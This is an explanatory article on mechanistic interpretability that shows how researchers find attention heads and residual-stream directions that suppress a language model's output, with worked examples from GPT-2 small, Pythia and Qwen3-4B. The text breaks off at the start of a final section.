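# Brakes in language models: how suppression of a behaviour is found, and whether it sits in particular attention heads

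## What is a brake in a language model, and what would it mean to locate one?

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Some of its internal parts raise the probability of a particular continuation, and others lower it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) uses the word "brakes" for parts that push against an answer the rest of the model is producing. In a slightly wider sense, a brake is any component, group of components or direction in the model's internal state whose presence lowers the probability of a given behaviour, such as repeating a name, copying a label or answering a harmful request. Locating a brake means finding which parts lower that probability and how many are needed to do it. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's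 behaviour by the computations inside it.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The heads and the MLP add their outputs to the existing vector instead of replacing it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Information stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative.

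After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for each vocabulary token. The result is a score called the token's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. If one token's logit is higher than another's by d, the first token is e^d times as probable as the second. Researchers give these differences in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A difference of 2 nats makes one token about seven times as probable as the other.

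Because the stream is a sum, the logit is a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out in a form that comes to this:

logit of a token = u·e + Σ u·(output of each head) + Σ u·(output of each MLP layer)

Here u is the token's stored vector and e is the embedding at the last position. Any term can be negative, in which case that part of the model pushes against the answer. The formula omits a normalisation step that rescales the final vector, but the sum works well in practice when the scale is fixed at its measured value. Gao and Gao added up all the contributions in Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, and matched the model's preference between two answers with a mean error of 0.045 nats. The formula includes only each component's direct effect, but a component can also change what later ones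 compute.

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position up to and including the current one. A softmax turns the dot products of the query and keys into attention weights that sum to one. The head also computes a value vector from each of these positions, averages the values according to the weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads is separable from what it writes, because different matrices govern the two. Two heads can therefore attend to the same word while one raises its logit and the other lowers it.

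An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately. Each of its many neurons responds to some pattern in that vector and adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by the strength of the response. A neuron can therefore also lower a token's score.

A direction is a fixed vector in the residual stream. The dot product of the stream with that vector measures how far the stream points along it, and researchers can add or subtract the vector while the model runs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and lists counterexamples in which the model's representation is not linear.

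### Two heads that write against the right answer

The best-known brakes were found in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once, and the task is called indirect object identification. Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a logit 3.56 higher than the repeated name's on average, or odds of about 35 to one, and ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

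To see which heads produce that gap, Wang and colleagues took one head at a time and replaced what it sends directly to the logits with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. The gap shrank when they did this to heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head), which are "name mover" heads that attend to "Mary" and copy it. The gap grew for heads 10.7 and 11.10, so in the intact model both work against the correct answer.

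The weights of heads 10.7 and 11.10 also indicate that they lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's value and output matrices and checked whether the name appeared among the five highest logits. For name movers, it did so more than 95% of the time. When they flipped the sign of the matrix, it did so 98% of the time for heads 10.7 and 11.10, compared with 12% for an average head. They called these two heads Negative Name Mover Heads.

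It was unclear why training would produce such heads. Wang and colleagues speculated that they hedge the model's predictions, since the training loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, later explained them as instances of a more general mechanism that lowers the logits of tokens which earlier layers are about to copy from the text. They also warned that a search for the components that help with a task can miss the ones that hinder it. In Wang and colleagues' study, for example, a reduced circuit without the negative heads (and without some backup heads) came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so that score would not have revealed the omission.

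### Writing against, blocking the read, and directions

Negative Name Mover Heads act as brakes directly, because their output has a negative dot product with the answer's vector. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 in the same circuit, which Wang and colleagues call S-Inhibition Heads (S for the subject, "John"), are a less direct brake. They come before the name movers and attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John". Their output enters the name movers' queries, so the name movers attend less to the first "John" and more to "Mary". The S-Inhibition Heads can therefore suppress "John" without directly lowering its logit.

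Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the four heads' outputs with those from sentences where the two names had swapped roles. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, and the name movers now copied "John". With further swaps, they separated two signals in the heads' outputs, the position of the repeated name and its identity. Position had more than twice the effect of identity (about 2.3 against 1.0 in logit difference).

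In a single sentence, S-Inhibition Heads hold back "John" and Negative Name Mover Heads hold back "Mary", so calling a component a brake only makes sense relative to a stated behaviour.

"Brake" can also mean a direction in the residual stream that lowers a behaviour whenever the stream points along it, whichever components put it there. In the standard example, one direction can steer a chat model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that finding such a direction does not show that it is the only way the model represents refusal. An explanation based on a direction is also compatible with one based on heads, since some components have to write the direction and others have to read it before it can affect the output.

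Showing that a component is a brake requires intervening on it and seeing the behaviour become more probable. It isn't enough to find that the component writes back the negative of what it reads from the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this, perhaps to free space for later layers. Clearing space in this way might not suppress any behaviour of interest.

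### Suppressed, outvoted or never promoted

A behaviour may fail to appear even when no brake is acting on it. The model may have promoted another behaviour more strongly, or not promoted this one at all.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, show the difference between suppressing the correct name and promoting a rival. They follow the Mary-and-John task through the training of Pythia, a family of models with published checkpoints. Early in training, these models go wrong systematically. At step 2000, the 160-million-parameter model ranks the correct name above the repeated one in only 31.7% of prompts. Dahiya and Blondin selected a set of heads that seemed to do harm and replaced their outputs with averages from prompts in which no name repeats, which improved the logit difference by 0.80. They then changed only the name that these heads read at its first mention,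 and the heads' contribution followed the new name. This showed that the heads were promoting the repeated name by copying it, rather than suppressing "Mary".

In the finished model, a different head makes "John" less likely, but this active suppression developed later in training than the copying it offsets. At step 2000, the head gave less than one percent of its attention to the repeated mention and had almost no direct effect against "John". When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the head's mature parameters into the early checkpoints of three model sizes, they recovered between 35 and 68 percent of the improvement that training eventually brought.

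A definition based on probability can blur this distinction. Because probabilities sum to one, any head that promotes "John" also makes "Mary" less probable, so removing it looks like releasing a brake on "Mary". Dahiya and Blondin partly address this with a three-name margin, which is the correct name's logit minus the larger of the logits for the repeated name and a name absent from the prompt. Replacing the copying heads raised this margin in all four models they tested, though the interval excluded zero in only two. A stricter test would leave out the rival and compare "Mary" with a name that doesn't appear in the sentence. A component was suppressing "Mary" if removing it raises "Mary" relative to that name, whereas it was promoting the rival if the only change is that "John" falls.

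A behaviour can be absent because nothing promotes it, as in a case Gao and Gao describe. Their prompts list sentences with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", and the model has to label a new sentence. Around ninety heads in the upper layers, which they call readers, find the earlier sentences of the same class and copy their label. When no label occurs twice in the prompt, Qwen3-4B produces a label only 10% of the time. This can be explained without a head that writes against labels. Each head's attention weights must sum to one, so when nothing draws the readers' attention elsewhere, they put most of it on the first position of the prompt, known as the attention sink, and copy nothing useful. A direction that registers repeated labels normally reduces their attention to the sink. When Gao and Gao added this direction to prompts without repeats, the sink's attention score fell by 1.75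 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching label's in the three readers they single out.

In Llama-3.2-3B, a group of heads acts as a brake that blocks reading by keeping the corresponding readers' attention on the sink. Ablating the group raises the model's preference for the correct label by about a nat. The two situations could not have been distinguished from the outputs alone. A suppressed item can also stay active inside the model. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), some middle-layer heads attended more to a concept's tokens when the prompt forbade the concept than when it mentioned the concept directly.

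### Localised and distributed, in numbers

Suppose that removing all of a brake's components together raises the margin, the gap in log-probability between two answers, by M nats. Localisation can be measured by the share of M that results from removing only the component with the largest effect, or by the smallest number of components whose joint removal gives half of M. A brake is localised if the share is large and the number is small, and distributed if the reverse is true. No natural cut-off separates the two, so giving both figures is more informative than giving the label alone.

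The suppression in Pythia seems to lie nearer the localised end, since transplanting the parameters of one head in each of the three model sizes recovered 35 to 68 percent of the improvement from training. But that improvement is in the model's overall preference for the correct name, and heads that promote "Mary" may also have contributed to it. Measuring the head's share of all the suppression of "John" would require removing every suppressing component.

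In Gao and Gao's labelling task, by contrast, the effect is spread over many heads. When the new sentence changes class, the margin in Qwen3-4B swings by 1.33 nats. Counting direct contributions, 14 heads account for half of the swing and 46 for 80%. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If no head can contribute more than β nats directly, a margin of M nats needs at least M/β heads, which Gao and Gao call the gain bound. The largest direct contribution they measured was 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. A swing of 1.3 between two prompts needs at least four, because a head can go from −0.2 to +0.2. These figures cover the whole answer, including the heads that promote it, but the bound applies equally to suppression that heads write directly into the logits. Gao and Gao name the heads when a few are necessary and sufficient, but when no single head is necessary, they describe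 a population of heads by the direction it reads or writes.

The count also depends on where in the computation it is taken. In the same experiment, copying the outputs of two heads in layers 22 and 23 from the changed prompt accounted for 0.53 nats, or 40% of the swing, because many later heads use those outputs. The same behaviour can therefore look concentrated in earlier layers and dispersed at the output. Individual shares also need not add up, because removing some heads can change what others contribute. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 small, the negative heads suppressed "Mary" less, and head 10.7 even began to promote it.

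### One vector, many writers

The sum that makes up the logit also explains how a brake can be simple and spread out at once. For any direction d,

d·(residual stream) = d·(embedding) + Σ d·(output of each earlier component)

Later components respond to the total along d, so forty heads that each add a little can have the same effect as one head that adds a lot.

Gao and Gao found this arrangement in the part of Qwen3-4B that records the class of each example sentence. About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 write this record as a single direction at the label token, and none of them carries more than 5% of the effect. Ablating six heads identified as writing it had no more effect than ablating six random heads from the same layers. The direction that registers repeated labels also has many sources. Ablating sixteen early heads that detect duplicates moved the stream's position along that direction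 from +18.3 to −0.3, roughly halfway to the −21 seen in prompts without repeats, while ablating sixteen random heads moved it by at most 0.7. Gao and Gao do not know where the other half comes from.

Both of these directions help to produce an answer, but the arithmetic is the same for a direction that suppresses one. Ablating heads one at a time could miss every component that writes such a brake. Subtracting the direction from the residual stream would switch off the whole brake at once, but would not show which components wrote it. Ablating a head may also remove much besides its contribution to the brake, because a head's output can vary along many dimensions, often 64 or 128 according to Elhage and colleagues.

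## How do researchers find components that suppress a behaviour?

Researchers look for brakes in four main ways. They measure how much each component's output contributes for or against an answer, remove a component's output, replace that output with the component's output from another prompt, or find a direction that separates prompts where the behaviour appears from prompts where it doesn't. The first method needs only an ordinary run of the model. In the other three, researchers alter the run and record what happens to the behaviour.

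All four need a number for the behaviour. The usual choice is the margin between an answer y and a rival y′ on a prompt x:

M(x) = log P(y | x) − log P(y′ | x)

When both answers are single tokens, this equals the difference between their logits.

### Measuring what a head writes

Direct logit attribution starts from the vector a that a head adds to the residual stream at the last position. The method projects a on the difference between the two answers' stored vectors u, also called unembedding vectors:

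direct contribution of a head = a · w, where w = u(y) − u(y′)

A negative value means that the head's own output favours the rival. The same projection works for an MLP layer or a single neuron.

To get contributions that add up to the real margin, researchers also have to include the normalisation step before the logits. Gao and Gao do this for models that rescale the final vector by its root-mean-square size ρ:

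M = (w·e + Σ w·(output of each head) + Σ w·(output of each MLP layer)) / ρ

Here e is again the embedding, and w now includes the learned gain that the normalisation applies to each coordinate. In Qwen3-4B, on prompts with twelve labelled examples, the margin averaged 0.68 nats. Attention heads in layers 30 to 35 contributed +0.66, those in layers 21 to 29 contributed +0.14, and the late MLP layers contributed −0.11.

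A head's contribution can also be split by the positions it reads from. Ferrando and colleagues give the term for position j, which for a margin becomes

αⱼ · (xⱼ W) · w

where αⱼ is the attention weight on position j, xⱼ is the residual stream there, and W is the product of the head's value and output matrices. For a head with a negative total, this split identifies the earlier word whose content the head turns into a push against the answer.

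Direct attribution misses brakes that act through other components, such as the S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small. It also attributes each nat to the last component that wrote it. In Gao and Gao's labelling task, the margin changes by 1.33 nats when the class changes. The heads in layers 30 to 35 wrote 1.12 of those nats, but they were partly passing on what earlier heads had collected. A negative score therefore only identifies a candidate, and researchers have to intervene on it to learn what it does.

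### Removing a head's output

Ablation replaces a component's output with a reference value r and compares the two margins:

effect of ablation = M(x, with a replaced by r) − M(x)

Ablating a brake gives a positive effect, because the model becomes more likely to produce the answer. Ablating a component that promotes the answer gives a negative one. The three common versions differ only in r:

- zero ablation: r = 0
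- mean ablation: r = the component's average output over a set of reference prompts
- resample ablation: r = the component's output on one other prompt

Zero ablation is the simplest test of whether the model needs a head. However, later layers may never have received a zero from that head during training, so some of the effect can come from the unfamiliar input. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes mean ablation as a way to reduce this risk.

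Mean ablation can miss a brake that is always on, because it leaves the constant part of a head's output in place. Suppose every prompt has the same right answer and a head always lowers that answer's margin by 0.2 nats. The head's average output also lowers the margin by 0.2 nats, so replacing the head's output with its average changes nothing, whereas zero ablation would raise the margin by 0.2 nats. To find such a brake, a researcher can take the average from other prompts, on which the brake is inactive. The problem is smaller when the right answer varies, as in Gao and Gao's labelling task, because a head that sometimes opposes one label and sometimes the other has an average output that favours neither.

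The reference prompts must also resemble the ones under study. Gao and Gao tested whether a chosen set of heads was enough to produce the labels by keeping those heads and replacing the outputs of all the others at the last position with averages. When the averages came from ordinary text, the margin fell to between −0.79 and −0.88 whether they kept the chosen heads, a random set or none. Those averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' normal outputs than averages from the task itself, and the late layers could no longer use the result.

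Resampling can make heads look like a brake when they aren't one. In an early version of the same test, Gao and Gao took each replacement from the next prompt in their dataset. For one kind of label, the next prompt contained the same sentences with a different pair of invented labels attached in the same way, so the replacements carried helpful information. The margin was 0.49 nats above the intact model's, as if the replaced heads had been suppressing the answer. When Gao and Gao instead drew the replacements from other prompts with the same pair of labels, the margin was 0.28 nats below the intact model's.

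### Exchanging outputs between two prompts

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one span. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The model first processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", while the researcher saves its internal values. It then processes a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". In the third run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's output with the value saved from the clean run. The result is usually a fraction:

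recovery = (M patched − M corrupted) / (M clean − M corrupted)

All three margins compare the clean answer, "Paris", with the corrupted one, "Rome". A recovery of 1 means this single output fully restores the clean margin, and 0 means it restores none of it.

When the patched component is a brake, recovery is negative. The brake's output on the clean prompt lowers the score for "Paris", so copying that output into the corrupted run lowers the score further and leaves the patched margin below the corrupted one. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports a real case from GPT-2 small, using pairs of Mary-and-John sentences that differ only in the names. Recovery was +1.02 for head 9.9, +0.32 for head 9.6, and −0.54 for head 10.7. Munigety calls 10.7 a backup head, but Wang and colleagues classified it as a Negative Name Mover Head, and the negative recovery fits their description.

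Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, copying a corrupted output into the clean run. For a brake, this raises the margin instead of lowering it. Ablation also raises the margin, but patching can raise it more. Suppose a head lowers the score of whichever name is correct by b nats. Removing the head from the clean run adds b to the margin, while replacing its output with one that lowers the other name's score by b nats adds 2b.

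Patching can only reveal components whose outputs differ between the two prompts. A brake that writes the same vector in both has a recovery of zero, however strong it is. Which heads a search can find therefore depends on which words differ between the prompts. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", they detected both Negative Name Mover Heads but only one of the three main name movers. When they changed the names at their first mention instead, almost every version of the method detected all three main name movers.

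Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings instead of changing a word. Zhang and Nanda found that this can make a helpful head look like a brake. Head 0.10 in GPT-2 small helps the model notice that a name has occurred twice, but its recovery was negative when noise was used. The noise had disrupted the head's attention pattern. It also disrupted the name movers, which put 58% of their attention on the correct name in clean sentences, but 26% on one name and 21% on the other when noise was added. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words whenever a suitable replacement exists.

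Zhang and Nanda also recommend measuring logit differences instead of probabilities, partly because a brake can be hard to detect when the probability it lowers is already small. After the change from "John" to "Mary", the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no brake could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay more than two standard deviations from the mean, which set the cut-off at −0.027. Negative head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it was missed. When they replaced every name with an unrelated one, the probability dropped to 0.0005 and neither negative head was detected, although the logit difference still revealed both. A component's effect on probability also depends on the starting probability. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1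 percentage point or by 40.

Patching can also reveal a component that counteracts a change made earlier in the model. Gao and Gao repeated their patch of the two heads in layers 22 and 23 of Qwen3-4B while holding the late MLP layers at their original values. The effect on the margin grew from 0.53 to 0.66 nats, so the late MLPs had been offsetting part of the change.

### Finding a direction and tracing its writers

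When many components contribute to a brake, it can be easier to find the vector they write together. Researchers collect the residual stream h at one layer and position for two groups of prompts, one where the model suppresses the behaviour and one where it doesn't. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

d = mean of h (suppressed) − mean of h (not suppressed)

Let D be d divided by its own length, so that D has length one. There are then two tests of the direction:

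adding: h becomes h + kD

projecting out: h becomes h − (h·D)D

If D is a brake, adding it to prompts where the behaviour normally appears should make the behaviour less likely. Projecting it out of prompts where the model normally suppresses the behaviour should bring it back. A natural value for k is the length of d, since the two groups lie that far apart along D.

Projecting out sets the stream's position along D to zero, which may not be a neutral value. Along the direction that registers repeated labels in Qwen3-4B, for example, zero lies roughly midway between prompts with repeats and prompts without. Ferrando and colleagues give a replacement that avoids the problem by inserting the value from another prompt, whose stream is h′:

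h becomes h − (h·D)D + (h′·D)D

Pushing a model's activations along a direction can suppress a behaviour even when pushing them the opposite way doesn't strengthen it. Gao and Gao trained a transformer of 3.4 million parameters on a synthetic labelling task in which looking up a label helped only if some label had already repeated. They took the mean difference in activations between prompts with and without repeats, then pushed prompts with repeats towards the "no repeat" side by the size of that difference. In two of the four training runs that had learned the task, the margin in favour of looking up the label fell from about 9 nats to 0.7 and 1.1, so the direction acted as a strong brake. In the other two, the push had little more effect than a random one. In the two runs where the brake worked, pushing prompts without repeats the opposite way raised the margin from 2.3 to 8.0 in one run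 and had no effect in the other.

In their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat locating components and steering a model as separate stages. Finding the components that write a direction requires a further calculation:

share of a component = D · (its mean output when suppressed − its mean output when not) / (length of d)

The shares of all earlier components and the embedding add up to one. A share only measures how much a component contributes to D on these prompts, so the researcher still has to ablate the contributing components and check that the stream moves along D and that the behaviour changes with it.

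The heads that write a signal may also be relaying it from elsewhere. In Qwen3-4B, heads in layers 20 to 23 read the repeat signal from the label tokens and write it at the last position. When Gao and Gao replaced the values these heads read with values from a prompt without repeats, they reproduced 93 to 100% of the difference along the direction. Replacing the keys, which affect where the heads attend, reproduced only 3 to 10%. The signal was therefore already present at the label tokens.

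The sign of a brake depends on the intervention:

| Measurement | Component that promotes the answer | Brake on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | positive | negative, if it writes to the logits directly |
| Change in margin after ablation | negative | positive |
| Recovery when its clean output enters a corrupted run | positive | negative |
| Change in margin when its corrupted output enters a clean run | negative | positive |
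| Change in margin after adding its direction | positive | negative |
| Change in margin after projecting its direction out | negative | positive |

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that eight heads each add 0.3 nats to the margin of one answer over another, for a total of 2.4 nats, and other heads together subtract 0.9 nats. The margin is then 2.4 − 0.9 = 1.5 nats. If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of the promoted one is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82.

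In case A, one head supplies 0.8 of the 0.9 nats of suppression, and several weak heads supply the rest. In case B, eighteen heads supply 0.05 nats each. The two models behave identically when intact. The table is based on the assumption that the heads' effects add together and that no other component compensates for a missing head.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact margin | 1.50 | 1.50 |
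| Intact probability | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Margin after removing the largest brake | 2.30 | 1.55 |
| Probability after removing the largest brake | 0.909 | 0.825 |
| Largest brake's share of the suppression | 89% | 6% |
| Heads needed for half of the suppression | 1 | 9 |
| Margin after removing all brakes | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Probability after removing all brakes | 0.917 | 0.917 |

Removing one head in case A recovers almost as much as removing all the brakes. In case B, removing one head raises the answer's probability by less than one percentage point, so a researcher who tested heads one at a time might conclude that nothing was suppressing the answer. Recovering half of the suppression in case B, 0.45 nats, takes the removal of nine heads.

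Ranking heads by how much they contribute to the answer can hide brakes. In both cases, the eight promoters come at the top of the list. The strong brake in case A has the largest effect of any head in the model, but it comes last when heads are sorted from most to least helpful, so a search that keeps only the top of the list misses it. Sorting by the absolute size of the effect would put it first, but the brakes in case B would still rank below all the promoters, because every brake there is six times weaker than every promoter.

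Adding signed effects together also hides brakes. If a layer contains one of the promoters (+0.3) and six of the weak brakes (−0.3 in total), its net contribution is zero and it appears to play no part. Gao and Gao found something similar in layers 22 and 23 of Qwen3-4B. They took the heads they had not yet assigned a role and ablated them one at a time. The effects almost cancelled, summing to −0.01 and −0.08 nats for two kinds of label. Removing the heads that helped changed the margin by a total of about −0.32 nats, and removing the apparent brakes changed it by about +0.28. Ablating all of these heads together lowered the margin by 0.36 and 0.19 nats, because removing the apparent brakes no longer helped once the other heads were gone. Separate totals for positive and negative effects would have revealed the suppression, but only joint removal showed that it depended on the other heads.

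Testing every combination of heads is impractical. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers of 32 heads, so testing each head alone takes 1,152 ablations per prompt, and testing every pair would take 662,976. Researchers therefore usually rank heads by their individual effects and then remove the top group together. This works if each brake has at least a small effect of its own. It can fail if two heads do the same job because, as Kadem and Zheng point out, removing either one then changes little while removing both changes a lot.

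### What makes a claim about a head credible

A rise in the margin after ablation is informative only when compared with the rise from ablating other heads. The standard comparison is a random set with the same number of heads from the same layers. The layers are matched because late heads write closer to the logits and may have larger effects whatever their role. In Qwen3-4B, ablating 24 random heads from the layers where Gao and Gao had found brakes raised the margin by 0.22 nats, compared with 1.39 for the brakes. Several random sets are better than one because they show how much the result varies by chance.

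One control for patching is to change the prompt in a way that should not affect the answer. Gao and Gao replaced an example sentence with another of the same class and length. This changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, and no output they copied from the altered prompt changed it by more than 0.06. Replacing the sentence with one from the other class changed it by 2.87 nats. The heads were therefore passing on the sentence's class, and little else about the sentence affected the answer.

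Researchers also need to choose heads on one sample of prompts and test them on another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the effect of removing a head varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. Averaged over 144 prompts, the estimate has a standard error of 0.025. Among 256 heads with no effect, about six will appear to raise the margin by 0.05 or more when removed, as much as each real brake in case B. Those six would look like a small group of brakes on the prompts used to pick them, but the effect would vanish on new prompts. For this reason, Gao and Gao confirmed each chosen set on a fresh sample of prompts. Changing the wording is a harder test. Munigety's negative recovery for head 10.7 was −0.58 with new places and objects and −0.54 in a reworded sentence, so it did not depend on one template.

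The equivalent control for a direction is a random direction of the same length, added at the same place. The result depends on the size of the push. In the small trained transformer, Gao and Gao first used a fixed push several times larger than the natural gap, and random directions also made the margin collapse. When the push equalled the natural gap, the margin in one run fell from 9.1 to 0.7 along the chosen direction, but only to 7.0 along a random one.

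Researchers can also check that an intervention had its intended effect, which is especially useful when the behaviour doesn't change. After ablating the components that write a direction, they can measure whether the stream has moved along it, and after changing what a head reads, they can look at the head's attention. When Gao and Gao added the repeat direction to prompts without repeats, the attention of one head that reads this direction dropped from 0.91 to 0.37 at the first position, which confirmed that the signal had reached the head. Researchers can test their code by patching everything that differs between two prompts, which must reproduce the second prompt's margin exactly. If the intervention worked and the margin still did not move, the head may be irrelevant or other components may have compensated for its absence.

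The last check is that the model still writes normal text. A margin compares only two answers, so it can stay the same while the model breaks down. If their probabilities fall from 0.82 and 0.18 to 0.0082 and 0.0018, the margin is still about 1.5, but 99% of the probability has gone to other tokens. A researcher can detect this by running the intact and altered models on unrelated text and computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions:

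KL = Σ P intact(t) · log [P intact(t) / P altered(t)]

The sum runs over all tokens t in the vocabulary, and the result is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability. It also helps to read some of the altered model's output, particularly when the behaviour is refusal. A chat model that produces gibberish has also stopped refusing, and a test that only counts refusal phrases would record this as a released brake.

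## Can a single attention head act as a brake?

The strongest case for a single-head brake is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that lower the logit of "Mary" in the Mary-and-John task. McDougall and colleagues, who label it L10H7, introduced the idea of copy suppression in 2023 to explain what this head does on ordinary text. A head performs copy suppression if it lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared in the text. On this account, head 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary" because the name movers have just copied "Mary", and it would do the same to almost any other copied word.

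### Copy suppression in three steps

McDougall and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with the opening of a proverb, "All's fair in love and". Components in earlier layers first predict a repeat of "love". Their outputs at the position of "and" point towards the stored vector for "love", so its logit is already high when the stream reaches head 10.7. This prediction is reasonable, because most words are more likely to occur once they have already appeared, but here it is wrong.

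In the second step, head 10.7 attends from "and" back to the earlier "love". The head computes its query from the stream at "and", which now contains the prediction, and this query matches the key at "love".

In the third step, the head adds a vector to the stream at "and" whose dot product with the stored vector for "love" is negative. This lowers the logit of "love", so "war" becomes more probable even though the head carries no information about "war". When the head is ablated, GPT-2 small continues the proverb with "love".

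To see how typical this is, McDougall and colleagues ran the model on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of completions where the head had its greatest effect, which account for half of its total benefit to the model's predictions. In 80% of the sample, all three steps were visible:

- a token from the context was among the model's ten most confident predictions just before the head;
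- that token was one of the two the head attended to most;
- it was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

The intermediate predictions come from the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at some depth by the stored token vectors, as if the model ended there. In one example, the head lowers the prediction of a second "Adobe" after "easy-to-guess", where the text continues with "passwords".

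Head 10.7 has a small average effect. Removing its direct path to the logits raised the model's loss (the average negative log-probability of the true next token) by about 0.010 nats, from about 3.03. Removing its paths through later components raised the loss by 0.0016 nats. The head therefore acts mainly by lowering logits directly. Most of its effect is on a small share of tokens.

### Evidence from the weights

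The text samples show what the head does on particular prompts. McDougall and colleagues also examined its weights, which let them test nearly every token in the vocabulary without choosing prompts. They represented each token t by a vector m(t), the output of the first MLP layer when it receives that token alone. If the head attends fully to t, its direct effect on the logit of any token s, leaving out normalisation, is

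effect on s = (m(t) W) · u(s)

where W is again the product of the head's value and output matrices and u(s) is the stored vector for s. A copy suppressor should give a strongly negative number when s and t are the same token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten that the head lowered most. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so this would happen by chance about once in 5,000 cases. Real prompts gave a similar result: when the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most lowered 78% of the time. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

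The second calculation concerns attention. Suppose the stream at the current position contains only the stored vector of a predicted token p. The head's attention score for an earlier token t is then proportional to

match = (u(p) Q) · (m(t) K)

where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. For 95.7% of tokens p, the highest-scoring t in the whole vocabulary was p itself. This result could have a simpler explanation, because GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to embed tokens and to score them. A head that looks for repeats of the current word might pass the test as well. McDougall and colleagues therefore replaced u(p) with m(p), the vector that represents a word actually present in the text, and the match became much weaker. The head responds to the word the model is about to produce more than to the word it has just read.

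Both calculations use idealised inputs, and the one for attention fits real prompts less well. McDougall and colleagues recomputed each attention score from the part of the stream that points along the stored vector of the candidate token, but this reproduced only 25% of the head's effect. Allowing for similar words and making other adjustments raised the figure to 61%. Some other part of the stream also guides the head's attention. They traced that part to the same components that write the prediction, at least in the name task, but could not say what it represents.

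The suppression also extends beyond exact repeats. In 42% of cases of strong attention on real text, the attended token was among the ten most lowered, but another token was lowered more. In nine out of ten of these cases, the two tokens were forms of the same word, such as "prisons" and "prison".

### What the 76.9% figure measures

McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression explains 76.9% of head 10.7's effect. To get this number, they trimmed the head until little except copy suppression remained. They made two cuts to the vectors that the head brings from earlier tokens:

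- They kept the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages.
- From each vector they kept only the part along the stored vector of the token it came from, and only if that part was negative.

In the proverb, what is left is the vector from "love", reduced to its push against "love".

They then compared the trimmed model's predictions with the intact model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over OpenWebText. As a baseline, they measured the same divergence after replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average:

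effect explained = 1 − (divergence with the trimmed head) / (divergence with the head averaged out)

A result of 76.9% means that trimming the head changed the predictions 23.1% as much as replacing its output with an average did. The first cut alone preserved 95.2% of the head's effect, and the second alone preserved 81.1%. On the one percent of completions where the head mattered most, both cuts together preserved 88.1%.

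The figure measures how much of the head's work is copy suppression. The localisation measures defined earlier would instead require the share of the model's copy suppression that this head performs. Head 11.10 also suppresses copied tokens, and a model could have many such heads that each score highly on this test.

The figure also depends on the measure used. Kullback–Leibler divergence gives most weight to tokens that are already probable, and the first cut keeps exactly those tokens. When McDougall and colleagues used the change in loss instead, the trimmed head reproduced 82% of the average change but only 45% of its absolute size from token to token. The two percentages differ because the head raises the loss on almost as many completions as it lowers it, and these changes largely cancel in the average. Many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50% on the original measure,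 although none scored as high as head 10.7. Its high score alone would therefore be weak evidence, and the case depends on the score's agreement with the weights.

### Suppression that develops after copying

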